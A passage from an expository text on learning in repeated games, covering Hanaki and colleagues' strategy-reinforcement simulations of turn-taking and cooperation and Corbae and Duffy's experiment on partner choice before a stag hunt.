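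### Learning strategies instead of actions

Hanaki and colleagues reply that people may reinforce whole strategies for repeated play, such as tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action.

Each agent can choose any strategy that needs to distinguish at most two situations, 26 in all for a game with two actions. An agent keeps its strategy for about 20 rounds on average. It then moves its estimate of that strategy's payoff a tenth of the way toward the average payoff it earned in those rounds, and chooses its next strategy with the softmax rule.

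Reinforcement has an advantage over belief learning when agents learn which strategy to follow across rounds, rather than which action to take in a single round. An agent can easily calculate what another action would have earned against the partner's last choice. But it cannot know what another strategy would have earned, because the partner might have responded differently in every later round. Reinforcement needs only the payoff from the strategy the agent used.

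In the simulation, 1,000 agents first learn over thousands of rounds with occasional changes of partner, to represent the experience people bring to the laboratory. They then play 50 rounds in fixed pairs, as the human subjects did.

In the battle of the sexes, many agents learned to take turns. A common strategy was to insist on one's preferred match once, give way until the partner had received its preferred match, and then insist again. Two agents using such strategies can recover from a bad start within three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, most agents reached the outcome that was best for both, usually with strategies that respond to the partner's last action. The results were weaker in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way.

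This shows that reinforcement can produce reciprocity and turn-taking without any concern for fairness, but it is weaker evidence that people learn this way. Hanaki and colleagues compared the general pattern of average payoffs and did not estimate the model from individual choices. They also tried many combinations of settings and reported the one that worked best across the same four games.

That choice put the action learners at a disadvantage, because they had to use the same softmax sensitivity. In the stag hunt, joint Stag paid 6, Hare paid 3 and playing Stag alone paid 1. An action learner that tried Stag once and failed had about a 1 percent chance of trying it again in the next round, so its poor results in this game are weak evidence about reinforcement learners that explore more. The failure to take turns is more serious, because no sensitivity would make an action learner alternate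 reliably.

Most of the learning in the model also happens before the experiment. An agent reconsiders its strategy only two or three times in 50 rounds, so much of what looks like learning in the second phase is a strategy responding to its partner. This part of the explanation is hard to test because nobody observed the human subjects' earlier experience.

Human data also suggest that people learn strategies and general principles as well as individual actions. According to Hanaki and colleagues, Erev and Roth found that reinforcement learning predicted play in the prisoner's dilemma much better when agents could choose tit-for-tat as well as the two basic actions. However, the modelers selected the extra strategy themselves, which weakens the test. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people also carry principles from one coordination game to another. When subjects played a series of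 similar stag hunts and a convention emerged, they played the payoff-dominant equilibrium. A learner with separate propensities for each game would have to start learning again in each new game.

### Choosing partners before a stag hunt

In *Experiments with Network Formation*, Corbae and Duffy (2007) let people choose both whom to play with and which action to choose. They ran eight sessions with 12 subjects each, divided into groups of four. Group members proposed links to each other, and a link formed only if both people proposed it. Each person then played five rounds of a stag hunt with all of their linked partners and had to choose the same action with each partner.

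Two partners who both played Stag earned 60 cents each, a subject who played Stag alone earned nothing, and Hare always paid 35 cents. A subject with several partners earned the average across them, and a subject with none earned 35 cents. Stag paid more than Hare if more than 58 percent of a subject's partners played it. After the links formed, the computer picked one person at random in each group and made that person play Hare for all five rounds. The others could only find out who it was by inferring it from their partners' choices.

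This makes pairs attractive. If a group forms two pairs, only one person is paired with the forced Hare player, and that person can switch to Hare after the first round. The other pair can play Stag throughout. Subjects can earn an average of about $2.29 over the five rounds this way, compared with about $1.94 if all four are linked to each other and everyone except the forced player plays Stag.

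Corbae and Duffy assigned each group of four its first network, then let the members choose their own links for another four or eight games. Groups that began as two pairs formed two pairs again in 50 percent of later games, and one pair with two people left alone in another 27 percent. By the last game, all of these groups had returned to two pairs. Groups that began with everyone linked, or in a ring, formed one or two pairs in only 25 to 30 percent of later games. But they almost never formed their original network again, and when they kept any network for more than three games, it was always two pairs.

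Across all groups, 28 percent of the networks that people chose consisted of two pairs, compared with 5 percent in a simulation with random proposals. The effect of the first network is better evidence that history matters than the median game provides, because the experimenters assigned people to groups at random and chose each group's starting point. Lasting differences between people are therefore an unlikely explanation. People may have repeated a network because everyone already knew it, which made repeating it the easiest way to coordinate proposals.

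The results agree with the partner-choice models on one point, that people can settle into small, stable groups, especially pairs. Kious and Tarrès prove that pairs can also form when reinforcement learners have to choose each other. But Corbae and Duffy designed their experiment to test an equilibrium theory, in which people form pairs to limit the damage from a forced Hare player. They did not fit a learning rule to the choices, and their subjects knew the payoffs and how the computer would pick that player.

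The experiment also gave subjects no opportunity for the sorting that double reinforcement produces. In every game, the computer picked a new forced player after the links had formed, so subjects had no reason to avoid someone because that person had been the forced player in an earlier game. Subjects had at most eight chances to choose partners, while the simulated agents had up to a million.

People could reach Stag without choosing their partners. When Corbae and Duffy removed the forced Hare player, subjects nearly always coordinated on Stag, whatever the network.
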